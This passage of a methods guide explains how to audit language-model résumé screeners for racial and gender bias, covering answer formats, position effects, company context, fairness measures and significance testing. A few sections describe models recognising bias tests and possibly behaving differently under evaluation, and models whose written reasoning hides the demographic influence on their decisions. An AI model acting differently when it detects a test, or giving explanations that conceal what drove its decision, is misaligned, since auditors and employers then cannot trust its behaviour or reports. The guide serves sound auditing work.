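If a model recognises the cue and shows no gap, that is evidence of equal treatment, provided the test was large enough to detect a gap. Chen and Xiao detected no effect on hiring decisions despite the high recognition rates. Any shared effect on the models' suitability scores was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100. If a model neither recognises the cue nor shows a gap, the auditor should repeat the test with a clearer cue before comparing that model with others.

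A dialect can affect a model's answers even if the model rarely identifies the user's group from it. OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from African American English, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models. It would therefore be a mistake to correct a measured gap by dividing it by the recognition rate.

A model can also look fair because it can't assess applicants. Webster audited eight AI platforms and found that several that appeared less biased failed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. An auditor can check for this by including a few résumés written for an unrelated job, which a competent screener should score much lower.

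### Résumés written by a model under test

Auditors often use a language model to write the résumés for their tests, which is a problem if the same model then judges them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. They had each of nine models write a new opening summary for every résumé, based on the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own summary with the original and picked the one it judged stronger.

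After the researchers adjusted for measures of writing quality, the larger models still favoured their own summaries over human-written ones by 67 to 82 percentage points. At 82 points, a model chooses its own summary 91 percent of the time and the human one 9 percent. The adjustment may have missed some real differences in quality. But in the three models the researchers also checked against human judgments, the preference persisted even when people thought the human summary was better.

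Models did not consistently prefer their own summaries to another model's. Before adjustment for quality, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to GPT-4o's by 28 points, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own by 39 points. In simulated shortlisting across 24 occupations, candidates with summaries written by the screening model were 23 to 60 percent more likely to get an interview than those with human-written summaries. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

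In a paired-résumé test, this preference cancels out of the score difference. Suppose a model's score is the sum of the applicant's quality $q$, a bonus $b$ for familiar writing, and an effect $c$ of the name. For the same résumé under a White and a Black name, the difference is

$$(q+b+c_W)-(q+b+c_B)=c_W-c_B$$

The bonus disappears because both versions contain the same writing. This wouldn't work if the auditor had a model write a separate résumé for each applicant.

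The bonus a model gives to résumés it wrote can change the callback gap even when the text is identical across groups, because it changes how many applicants are close to the cut-off. Suppose two models each deduct two points for a Black name and accept anyone with 70 or more. Model X adds no bonus, while Model Y wrote the résumés and adds ten points to all of them. Of 100 applicants, 50 have a quality score of at least 70, including six with 70 or 71. Another 42 score between 60 and 69, including two with 60 or 61. Putting Black names on all 100 résumés would therefore reduce callbacks from 50 to 44 under Model X, but only from 92 to 90 under Model Y.

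| | Accepted under White names | Accepted under Black names | Callback gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, no bonus | 50% | 44% | +6 |
| Model Y, ten-point bonus | 92% | 90% | +2 |

Models X and Y penalise Black names equally, but Y shows a gap a third the size of X's because Y wrote the résumés and accepts nearly every applicant.

Tan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write their neutral résumés and tested four other Gemini models. It is unclear whether a model favours text written by another model from the same developer, since Xu and colleagues compared only models from different developers. The safest choice is to use résumés written by people. If that isn't practical, the auditor can use a model from a developer that isn't in the comparison, or split the writing among several models and check whether the gaps depend on which model wrote the résumés. Reporting each model's overall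 acceptance rate beside its callback gap would also help readers spot a case like model Y.

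## Choosing the question and the surrounding context

Once the résumés are ready, the auditor has to decide what to ask about them and what else to put in the prompt. The same model can look fair with one answer format, such as a score, and biased with another, such as a choice between two applicants.

In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) gave 22 models a job description and two résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time. The models chose the woman more often. According to the Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, this disparity did not appear when models evaluated the résumés individually, and their assessments were closer to parity.

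Vohra and Ravikiran investigated a similar reversal. In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating applicants one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side. To test whether this happens in hiring, lending and medical triage, they sent 40,726 requests to five models, using a 1–5 rating, a yes-or-no decision and a ranking of four applicants. They planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants) in each field and format.

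None of the 36 differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, Black names had an advantage of 0.047 points on the five-point rating, about half the advantage in the aid benchmark, and shortlisting rates differed by only 0.2 percentage points. The ranking tests could have missed small effects, especially in lending and triage. Still, the result shows that changing the format doesn't always change the conclusion, so an auditor has to test whether it does.

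### Scores

A score can show differences too small to change a decision. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) compared six answer formats, using four open-weight models and 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. The formats were a yes-or-no decision, a 1–5 rating, a 0–100 score, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés, and a ranking of four. For each job, they wrote a résumé that met every requirement, then made versions with up to three required qualifications removed or up to three preferred ones added.

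The first number in each cell below is the percentage of jobs for which the model's average answer fell when the résumé lost three required qualifications. The second is the percentage for which the average answer rose when the résumé gained three preferred qualifications.

| Model | Yes or no | 1–5 rating | 0–100 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 36 / 14 | 71 / 21 | 93 / 100 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86 / 29 | 100 / 71 | 100 / 100 |
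| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14 / 0 | 71 / 14 | 100 / 64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79 / 0 | 93 / 29 | 100 / 100 |

The comparison slightly favors the 0–100 score, because the researchers counted any change in the average, and the average on a fine scale nearly always changes a little. But random changes would go in the right direction only about half the time, and most of the figures for the 0–100 score are close to 100%.

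The same sensitivity helps detect the effect of a name. In a separate test, Nemotron-3-Ultra gave one orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 under Hispanic men's names and 85 under South Asian women's names. A yes-or-no question would probably have missed this difference, because the model's yes-or-no answers best match a cut-off of 56 and both medians are above it. An employer who interviews only applicants scoring 80 or more would typically reject this résumé under a Hispanic man's name but accept it under a South Asian woman's.

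Scores from different models are not on the same scale. The cut-off that best matched each model's yes-or-no answers was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for the other two. If an auditor applied a cut-off of 70 to all four, the first two would reject some applicants they would accept when asked for a yes or no. A fairer comparison uses a separate cut-off for each model, chosen so that every model accepts the share of applicants the employer plans to interview.

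A checklist of qualifications can help explain a score. The models in Roy and colleagues' experiment labelled each qualification as present, absent or unclear. All four reliably noticed added qualifications, but the share of missing ones they detected ranged from 26 percent for MiniMax-M3 to 87 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An auditor could use the same format to check whether a model overlooks missing qualifications more often on résumés with some names than with others.

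### Yes-or-no decisions

A yes-or-no question measures the outcome that matters most to applicants, and its answers give the callback gap directly. But it misses any preference too weak to change the decision. MiniMax-M3 gave a software engineer's résumé an average score of 72.0. The average was 59.5 for a version that lacked three of the required qualifications and 81.2 for a version with three more preferred ones. The model shortlisted all three versions every time, so a name that shifted the score by a few points could not have changed those decisions.

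Most pairs of applications get the same answer under both names, so an auditor needs many pairs. Gao and colleagues used 24,024 for each model.

In a working screener, the model may have to return its decision through a function call, filling in a field that another program reads. Vohra and Ravikiran repeated their yes-or-no test this way and again found no clear gap in hiring. The estimated gap was 1.5 points, with an uncertainty range of −1.2 to 4.2, so the test could not rule out a modest difference.

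### Pairs, ties and forced choices

Asking a model to choose between two applicants can reveal a slight preference, because it can pick only one, but it can also make a model with no preference appear to have one.

Chen and Xiao ran 41,717 paired comparisons on nine models under three sets of instructions, which forbade, allowed or encouraged ties. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so in at least 94 percent of comparisons. When they couldn't, they overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé came first. The forced choices also produced a selection ratio of 0.39 for minority versions of the résumé against the Anglo version, less than half the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. This disparity disappeared when ties were allowed.

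Suppose a model compares 100 pairs of equally good applicants and must always pick one. It picks the Anglo applicant 72 times and the minority applicant 28 times, a ratio of 28/72, or 0.39. If the same model can choose a tie, it does so for 96 pairs and splits the other four evenly, for a ratio of 1. The 0.39 ratio, which looks like severe discrimination, comes almost entirely from pairs for which the model would have chosen a tie if allowed.

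Résumés with extra text also did better in forced choices. Chen and Xiao compared résumés that had an additional section on activities and interests with versions that lacked it. Those with the section were chosen 64.8 percent of the time when it gave no sign of ethnicity, and between 58.8 and 63.4 percent of the time when it suggested a particular background. An auditor who tested only a Chinese or Indian version against the shorter résumé might wrongly conclude that the model favoured those applicants. Both résumés in a pair should have the same sections, at about the same length.

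Vohra and Ravikiran always allowed ties, arguing that a model forced to rank identical applications can only answer arbitrarily. This is sensible for measuring a model's preferences. But an employer with one interview slot has to choose, and if the screener consistently breaks ties against one group, applicants in that group lose interviews. An auditor should forbid ties only if the employer's screener does, and should report those results separately from the results of tests that allow ties.

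Allowing ties creates a different problem. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models the same application under four names, one for each race, the models tied all four every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so ties between otherwise identical applications are not evidence about race specifically. Models also don't always tie when they should. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* found that they did not reliably abstain when two candidates were equally qualified.

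The solution is to compare applicants of different quality and balance the groups across many comparisons. Vohra and Ravikiran put four applications of different strengths in each prompt. Across all prompts, names from each race appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every place in the list, so averaging across prompts isolated the effect of race, which no single prompt did. The models never tied all four applicants in these lists. In an enlarged version of the hiring test, the difference between Black and White names was only 0.008 of a rank position.

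### The position effect

Models that compare applicants often favour one position in the list. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference, although the data were insufficient to establish that the position effect was truly larger.

The position that models favour varies between studies. Chen and Xiao's models preferred the first résumé when they had to choose, but all four of Roy and colleagues' models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. When the stronger résumé came first, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked it less than half the time. In lists of four, the strongest résumé did best when it was listed last. So position can outweigh differences in quality, and *Fragile Preferences* (2025) likewise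 found that order could lead models to choose a strictly worse option. It also found that position effects were typically stronger than gender effects.

An auditor can separate the two effects by showing every pair in both orders. Let $a$ be the share of comparisons the White-named résumé wins when it comes first, and $b$ the share it wins when it comes second, with a tie counting as half a win. Then

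$$\text{name effect}=\frac{a+b}{2}-\frac{1}{2},\qquad \text{position effect}=\frac{a-b}{2}$$

If a model picks the White-named résumé 83 percent of the time when it is listed first and 23 percent when it is listed second, the average is 53 percent. The name effect is therefore 3 points above an even split, and the position effect is 30 points in either direction. An auditor who always listed the White-named résumé first would see only the 83 percent and might report a large racial bias.

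Four applicants can be listed in 24 possible orders. Roy and colleagues tested all of them, but an auditor on a smaller budget can use a balanced selection, as Vohra and Ravikiran did. The résumés' labels need to rotate too. In *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026), shuffling the labels showed that much of one model's apparent preference for the first résumé in a list came from a preference for the letter "A".

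### Tests that models recognise

Four copies of one résumé under four names look nothing like normal recruitment. If a model recognises a bias test and answers more carefully than usual, it will look fairer in the audit than it is.

Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of the requests it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. In one version of the question, the model chose from five options, including a test of fairness or demographic bias. In the other, it answered in its own words. The table gives the percentage of requests that models called bias tests.

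| Request | Chosen from options | In the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Same application, names from four races | 100% | 89% |
| Same application, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Varied applications, names from four races | 70% | 2% |
| Varied applications, names from one race | 74% | 5% |

The last row contained no racial comparison, yet models picked the bias-test option almost three-quarters of the time, evidently because the list of options suggested it. When models answered in their own words, varying the applications hid the test almost completely, and none described a single application as a bias test.

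The wording of such questions also makes it hard to compare how well different models recognise tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that a prompt chosen because it revealed one model's ability to recognise tests could perform close to chance on another.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's answers, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that, in a donation task unrelated to hiring, bias fell greatly in almost every model when researchers added a note saying the prompt was part of an evaluation. But a study cited in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) found that models' behaviour changed little when they mentioned being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran could not settle the question for hiring, because the requests that models recognised as tests were also the ones with identical applications, where a tie is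 the natural answer.

The precautions take little effort in any case. An auditor can submit one résumé per request, vary the applications in any list, and leave out words such as "test" and "bias" unless they appear in the employer's own prompt.

### Company descriptions and selection rules

Test prompts tend to be short. In their rating prompt, Vohra and Ravikiran told the model only that an application was under review and asked for its priority. An employer's prompt might also describe the company and the job, and specify how selective to be.

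*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether this extra information matters. The researchers took more than a hundred real résumés from people in information technology and changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. The models showed little bias when the prompt was simple. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page.

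GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all accepted Black applicants more often than White ones, by 6 to 9 percentage points, when given a description of Meta. Four open-weight models shifted in the same direction. The table below averages the published results over the four anti-discrimination instructions. A negative gap favours Black applicants.

| Model | Accepted, simple prompt | Gap, simple prompt | Accepted, with Meta description | Gap, with Meta description |
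|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 95% | −0.4 | 80% | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | −0.5 | 83% | −3.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86% | +0.7 | 53% | −10.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | −2.0 | 40% | −11.6 |

Whenever extra context produced a gap, it favoured Black applicants over White applicants and women over men. The gender gaps were usually smaller. The gaps reached about 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 points for some individual combinations of model, context and instruction. Meta's description included phrases about people from all backgrounds, but removing them made little difference. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

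The answer format mattered here as well. When the researchers asked the three proprietary models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision, they no longer detected a racial gap. They then added a rule that only applicants in roughly the top 10 percent should get an interview, and a gap of about 5 to 8 points in favour of Black applicants returned. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in this part, because the newer model rejected nearly everyone under the rule.)

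Part of the explanation may be that the extra context made the models stricter. With the simple prompt, the open-weight models accepted between 86 and 95 percent of applicants, which left few borderline cases for a name to affect. The two models whose acceptance rates fell most also developed the largest gaps. The company description may therefore have exposed a preference that had little effect when the models accepted most applicants.

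Strictness probably isn't the whole explanation. With the simple prompt, GPT-4o already rejected about a quarter of applicants, and its gap was about −1 point. With the Meta description, it rejected about 40 percent, and the gap grew to −6.6 points. An auditor could separate the effect of strictness from that of the company description by making the simple prompt stricter until it accepts the same share of applicants as the detailed one. If the gap is still larger with the detailed prompt, the description has an effect of its own.

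A selection rule in the prompt is not enough to control how strict the model is. Gemma 3 27B still accepted more than three-quarters of applicants when its prompt included the top 10 percent rule and a description of General Motors. The auditor has to check the acceptance rate and adjust the prompt, or ask for scores and set the cut-off afterwards.

### Reasons that omit race and gender

Employers may not be able to catch discrimination by reading a model's explanations. Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for mentions of race or gender, using keywords and a review by GPT-4o. They found none, even where the decisions showed a clear gap between groups.

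The study also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender. In one case, the model received a military IT specialist's résumé under two names. For Tamika Williams, it described the skills as transferable and recommended an interview. For Todd Baker, it cited the military background and a lack of modern technology experience, and rejected him. Some of the 63 changes may have been random, but overall the model's acceptance rates in this setting were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female applicants.

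*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports a similar result from an automated search across seven models and three kinds of decision. Race and gender affected hiring decisions without appearing in the models' reasoning. A model's plausible explanation for one decision is therefore weak evidence of fairness, so the auditor has to compare decisions across matched résumés.

### Colleges and job advertisements

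Karvonen and Marks also tested whether an applicant's college could have the same effect as a name. They removed names from the résumés and added a line saying the applicant belonged to the alumni technology network of Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or of Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. They chose the two pairs of colleges from the same two cities and with broadly similar academic standing.

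When the prompt included the Meta description, all four open-weight models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, by an average of about 2 points for Gemma 2, 3 for Gemma 3 27B, and 8 for both Gemma 3 12B and Mistral Small. A college can also suggest prestige or a particular education, and Morehouse is a men's college, so the gaps may not reflect race alone. The study's best evidence that race played a part is that the gaps shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal representation of race, which they had located using other text.

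The wording of a job advertisement may also matter. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small open-weight models how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate on a scale from 1 to 10. For women, the average score was 7.53 when the advertisement used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive", but 6.72 when it used words such as "competitive" and "decisive". The change for men was smaller and not statistically significant.

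The wording of the job advertisement also affected scores differently by race. When it stressed diversity, Black candidates averaged 8.45 and White candidates 7.16. When it stressed "seamless cultural fit" and tradition, the averages fell to 6.25 and 6.16, so Black candidates' lead shrank from 1.29 points to 0.09. Mistral, however, scored non-White candidates 1.27 points lower than White candidates under the second wording.

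These results are a reason to test an employer's real advertisement, but they may not carry over to résumé screening. The models were recommending jobs to candidates, and the prompts stated each candidate's race or gender but included no résumé or other background. The stated race or gender may therefore have had an unusually large effect.

### Do the newer audits contradict the context experiment?

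Karvonen and Marks (2025) found gaps of up to 12 points, while Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) and Chen and Xiao (2026) found no reliable differences in hiring. Both sets of results can be correct, because the experiments differed in almost every relevant respect.

| | Karvonen and Marks | Vohra and Ravikiran | Chen and Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Proprietary and open-weight, from 2024 and 2025 | Newer proprietary and open-weight | Open-weight, 8 to 36 billion parameters |
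| Cue | Names and pronouns, or a college | Names | Activities and interests |
| Context | Company description, selection rule | None | Job description |
| Hiring question | Yes or no | Rating, yes or no, ranking | Yes or no, score |

The newer models may treat applicants more evenly. It's also possible that the company descriptions produced the gaps, and neither of the 2026 audits used them. Leniency may explain Chen and Xiao's null result on shortlisting, since most of their models accepted everyone, but it can't explain Vohra and Ravikiran's null result, because their models shortlisted only 56 percent of applicants.

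Another 2026 study, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, suggests that some recent models still show gaps. Five models scored matched résumés in a Japanese setting, and one criterion was fit with Japanese workplace culture. Women's names received higher scores on average, and the difference was statistically significant for four of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study covers only gender in one country, so it can't show whether a company description would produce a racial gap in the models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested. Testing that would require giving the same current models the same résumés with and without the description.

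### A minimum set of tests

An audit to help an employer choose a model should start with the employer's real prompt and answer format. It should also ask for a 0–100 score for one résumé at a time, because scores can reveal a preference that changes few decisions. If the employer already uses scores, the audit should also ask for a yes-or-no decision.

The auditor should run both formats in three contexts:

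| Context | What the prompt contains | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Job description only | Whether a gap appears without extra detail |
| Company | The same, plus the employer's description of itself and its real job advertisement | Whether the wording changes the gap |
| Selective | The same as the company context, but with acceptance rates close to the employer's | Whether a gap appears among borderline applicants |

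With 200 résumés, each under two names, this comes to 2,400 requests per model before any repeats. The auditor needs to test pairs and rankings only if the employer's screener compares applicants. These tests need applicants of varying quality, balanced orders and labels, and an option to declare ties. If the screener forbids ties, the auditor should also run the tests without that option.

The auditor should also check that the groups are balanced in every smaller follow-up test. When Vohra and Ravikiran tested rewordings of their rating prompt, their follow-up sample paired Black names with weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the ones with White names. One rewording seemed to put Black applicants 0.42 points behind White ones, but when the researchers compared the same applications, it made almost no difference to the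 gap.

Testing two formats in three contexts gives the auditor six chances to find a gap for each group, and adding rankings gives more. The auditor should therefore decide before collecting any data which combination will provide the main result. The natural choice is the one closest to how the employer will use the model.

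## Measuring the gap and testing whether two models differ

The tests give the auditor a list of decisions or scores for each model. The auditor then summarises each list as a number, works out how much of that number could be chance, and compares the models. Published audits use several measures, and the same result can look trivial on one and serious on another.

### Four measures of one result

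Suppose a screener scores 1,000 résumés under White names and again under Black names, and accepts any that reach 70 out of 100. It accepts 600 under White names and 570 under Black names.

The callback gap is the difference between the two rates, +3 percentage points. The impact ratio divides the lower rate by the higher one, which gives 57/60, or 0.95. The log discrimination ratio, the measure that Wang and colleagues use, is the natural logarithm of the Black rate divided by the White rate:

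$$\ln\frac{0.57}{0.60}=-0.05$$

Its sign runs the opposite way from the callback gap's, so a negative value here means a disadvantage for Black names.

The standardised score difference is the average score under White names minus the average under Black names, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread across applicants. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 and the cutoff for acceptance is 70, acceptance rates of 60 and 57 percent imply averages of 72.53 and 71.76. The difference is 0.77 points, or 0.08 standard deviations.

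A stricter screener with the same 3-point gap gets very different values on the other three measures:

| Measure | 60% White, 57% Black | 6% White, 3% Black |
|---|---|---|
| Callback gap | +3 points | +3 points |
| Impact ratio | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Log discrimination ratio | −0.05 | −0.69 |
| Standardised score difference | 0.08 | 0.33 |

A callback gap means little without the acceptance rate, because a gap that is small in relative terms when most applicants are accepted can halve the chances of applicants with Black names when few are. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, acceptance rates ranged from 13 percent for GPT-oss-120b to 91 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 percentage points gives an impact ratio of about 0.98 (the lower group's acceptance rate divided by the higher group's). At GPT-oss-120b's acceptance rate, the same gap would give a ratio of about 0.85.

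The gap and the ratio also change when an employer moves the cut-off, even if the model's preference stays the same. If the first screener's cut-off rose until it accepted 6 percent of résumés under White names, it would accept about 5.1 percent under Black names, given the same 0.08 difference in scores. The gap would shrink from 3 points to 0.9, but the impact ratio would worsen from 0.95 to 0.86. The standardised difference is the most stable of the four measures for comparing a lenient model with a strict one, but calculating it requires the models' scores.

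Logarithms are useful for averaging ratios of acceptance rates. If one model accepts Black applicants at half the White rate and another at twice the White rate, the ratios average 1.25, which wrongly suggests an overall advantage for Black applicants. Their logarithms, −0.69 and +0.69, average zero.

Wang and colleagues calculated their ratios from forced choices between two candidates, which makes the ratios hard to compare with ratios of acceptance rates. Their pooled estimate for Black candidates is +0.079, which means Black candidates were selected 8 percent more often than equally qualified White candidates, or about 52 percent of the time instead of 50. A preference that only breaks ties could produce this result and still change very few yes-or-no decisions.

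### The four-fifths rule as arithmetic

Four US agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), introduced the four-fifths rule in 1978, in guidelines that generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers (EEOC, 2024).

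Raghavan and Kim (2026) stress in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the rule has never been the legal test for discrimination, and they show how much its result depends on how selective the employer is. An employer who hires 2 percent of White applicants and 1.5 percent of Black applicants fails with a ratio of 0.75, although the gap is half a percentage point. An employer who hires 90 percent of White applicants and 73 percent of Black applicants has a gap of 17 points but passes with a ratio of 0.81.

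The rule also ignores sample size. Raghavan and Kim compare a firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women with one that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. Both hire women at 0.67 times the rate of men, but if the second firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have flagged it for adverse impact against men.

A paired-résumé test can also produce an impact ratio, though the four-fifths rule was written for real applicants. The largest gender gap Gao and colleagues found was 5.80 percentage points in favour of women, from Claude 3 Haiku. Because that model accepted only a quarter of applicants, the ratio is about 0.79, just under the rule's 0.8 threshold.

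A vendor can also choose a cut-off at which two groups pass at similar rates even though the scores still favour one of them. Raghavan and Kim warn that this can hide a disparity that matters later, when a recruiter works down the list in order of score. An auditor who has the scores should therefore report them as well as the ratio.

The rule's official status may soon change. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines. Final action was projected for November, and the change would take effect in January 2027. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The EEOC said in its summary that the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

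### Testing one model's gap

Gao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo 24,024 pairs of profiles. In 22,628 pairs, the model gave the same answer under both names. The other 1,396 were discordant pairs. In 953 of them the model accepted only the White-named applicant, and in 443 only the Black-named one. The callback gap is therefore (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

If names made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. In 1,396 tosses, heads should come up about 698 times, and seldom more than 37 above or below that. The White-named applicant won 255 more times than expected. McNemar's test, which Karvonen and Marks also used for their hiring audit, turns this comparison into a single statistic. If $b$ is the number of pairs in which only the White-named applicant succeeds and $c$ the number in which only the Black-named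 one does, then

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(510-1)^2}{1396}\approx 186$$

The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if names made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which here requires a statistic above 3.84. The observed value of 186 is far above that threshold.

A small audit can find a bigger gap with much weaker evidence. Suppose an audit of 200 pairs finds ten discordant ones, eight favouring the White name and two the Black name. The gap is 3 points, but the statistic is only 2.5. With so few discordant pairs, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly, which gives a p-value of 0.11.

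The auditor should also report a range of plausible values for the gap. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one sample to another. For $n$ pairs, it is

$$SE=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

For GPT-3.5-turbo, the standard error is 0.155 percentage points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 1.82 to 2.43 points.

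### Resampling by job posting

This formula treats all 24,024 pairs as independent, but Gao and colleagues used only 6,006 job postings, with four pairs for each. If a model reacts to names more strongly for some jobs than others, the four pairs from one posting will tend to give similar results, and the sample will contain less information than 24,024 independent pairs would. If all four always gave the same result, the true standard error would be twice what the formula gives.

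The researchers dealt with this by resampling, also known as the bootstrap. They drew 6,006 postings at random from the original set, returning each one before the next draw, so some appeared several times and others not at all. They kept all four pairs for each posting drawn. They then calculated the gap in this new sample and repeated the process 2,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval.

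For GPT-3.5-turbo, the interval again runs from 1.82 to 2.43, so grouping by posting made almost no difference, but auditors can't count on this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small. If a standard error is half its proper size, a result that appears to be 1.96 standard errors from zero is actually less than one away.

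Resampling postings doesn't account for the choice of names. Gao and colleagues drew their names from fixed lists, so the same names recur across postings. Their interval therefore shows how the gap might vary with other jobs, but not with other names. An auditor who wants to generalise to new names has to resample the names too. An audit that reuses a few base résumés under many names has a similar problem, because adding names doesn't show how the gap might vary with other résumés.

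Averages over several prompts need similar care. Karvonen and Marks averaged each gap over four anti-discrimination instructions and combined the standard errors as if the four results were independent. If the same résumés appear under all four instructions, the results share some sampling error, and the true uncertainty is probably larger than they calculated.

With enough data, even a negligible difference becomes statistically significant. In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026), an audit of embedding models for recruitment, a difference of 0.0046 in average cosine similarity had a p-value near zero. The researchers instead calculated one bias score per profession for each model and compared the models across 28 professions.

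### How often the decision flips

The callback gap is a net figure, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. The share of discordant pairs shows how often changing the name changed the decision, whichever group gained. These figures come from the counts in Gao and colleagues' audit:

| Model | Accepted | Callback gap | Discordant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 5.8% |
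| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | 11.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | 2.3% |

GPT-oss-120b had almost no gap, but its decisions often changed when the name did. It accepted roughly 3,100 applicants under White names and rejected 1,382 of the same profiles, more than two in five, under Black names. It accepted another 1,421 profiles only under Black names. Gemma-4-31B had a larger and statistically significant gap, but it changed its decision in only one pair in 44.

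A model can change its answer even when the input stays the same, so a flip doesn't prove that the name mattered. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) scored 572 unchanged résumés seven times with each of four models, then compared each run's top five candidates for a job with the top five by average score. A typical GPT-6 Luna run left out 29.6 percent of the top five by average score. Adding a name or a demographic label to a résumé pushed between 24.5 and 50.0 percent of the original top-five candidates off the list, depending on the group, so much of that movement could be run-to-run variation.

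JEV, a model that returns probabilities for preset answers instead of writing text, was much steadier. Its shortlists changed by 2.9 percent between runs and by up to 8.2 percent when the researchers added a demographic cue.

Besides resubmitting identical résumés, an auditor should swap one White name for another and count how often the decision changes. If Black–White swaps flip 12 percent of decisions and White–White swaps flip 11 percent, most of the flips come from changing the name at all, or from chance, and not from race. Applicants still have reason to object to such arbitrary decisions.

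### One significant gap and one insignificant gap

Gao and colleagues found a significant gap of −0.61 points for GPT-4o-mini and a nonsignificant gap of −0.35 points for Claude 3 Haiku. These two tests do not show that GPT-4o-mini is biased and Claude 3 Haiku is not, or even that GPT-4o-mini is more biased. Drawing either conclusion from such results is probably the most common error in comparisons between models.

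The statistician Andrew Gelman gives an example in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, both with a standard error of 10. The first is clearly significant and the second clearly isn't, but the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of 14.1, which is well within the range of chance. In *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman shows that the same applies to p-values as far apart as 0.2 and 0.005. These correspond to estimates 1.3 and 2.8 standard errors from zero, and two identical experiments could easily differ by that much.

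A larger estimated gap can fail to reach statistical significance if the model's scores are noisy. In Ul Haq and colleagues' audit, stating that an applicant was Black instead of White raised JEV's score by 0.20 points out of 100, a significant effect. The same change raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score by 0.30 points, but this effect wasn't significant because that model's scores vary more between runs. The researchers warn that the lack of significant effects in the GPT models "does not imply absence of bias".

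### Testing the difference itself

To compare two models, the auditor subtracts one gap from the other and tests the result. If $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gaps, and the errors in the two estimates are independent, then

$$z=\frac{g_A-g_B}{\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2}}$$

A value of $z$ beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the usual threshold. The published intervals imply standard errors of about 0.13 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.19 for Claude 3 Haiku:

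$$z=\frac{-0.61-(-0.35)}{\sqrt{0.13^2+0.19^2}}\approx-1.1$$

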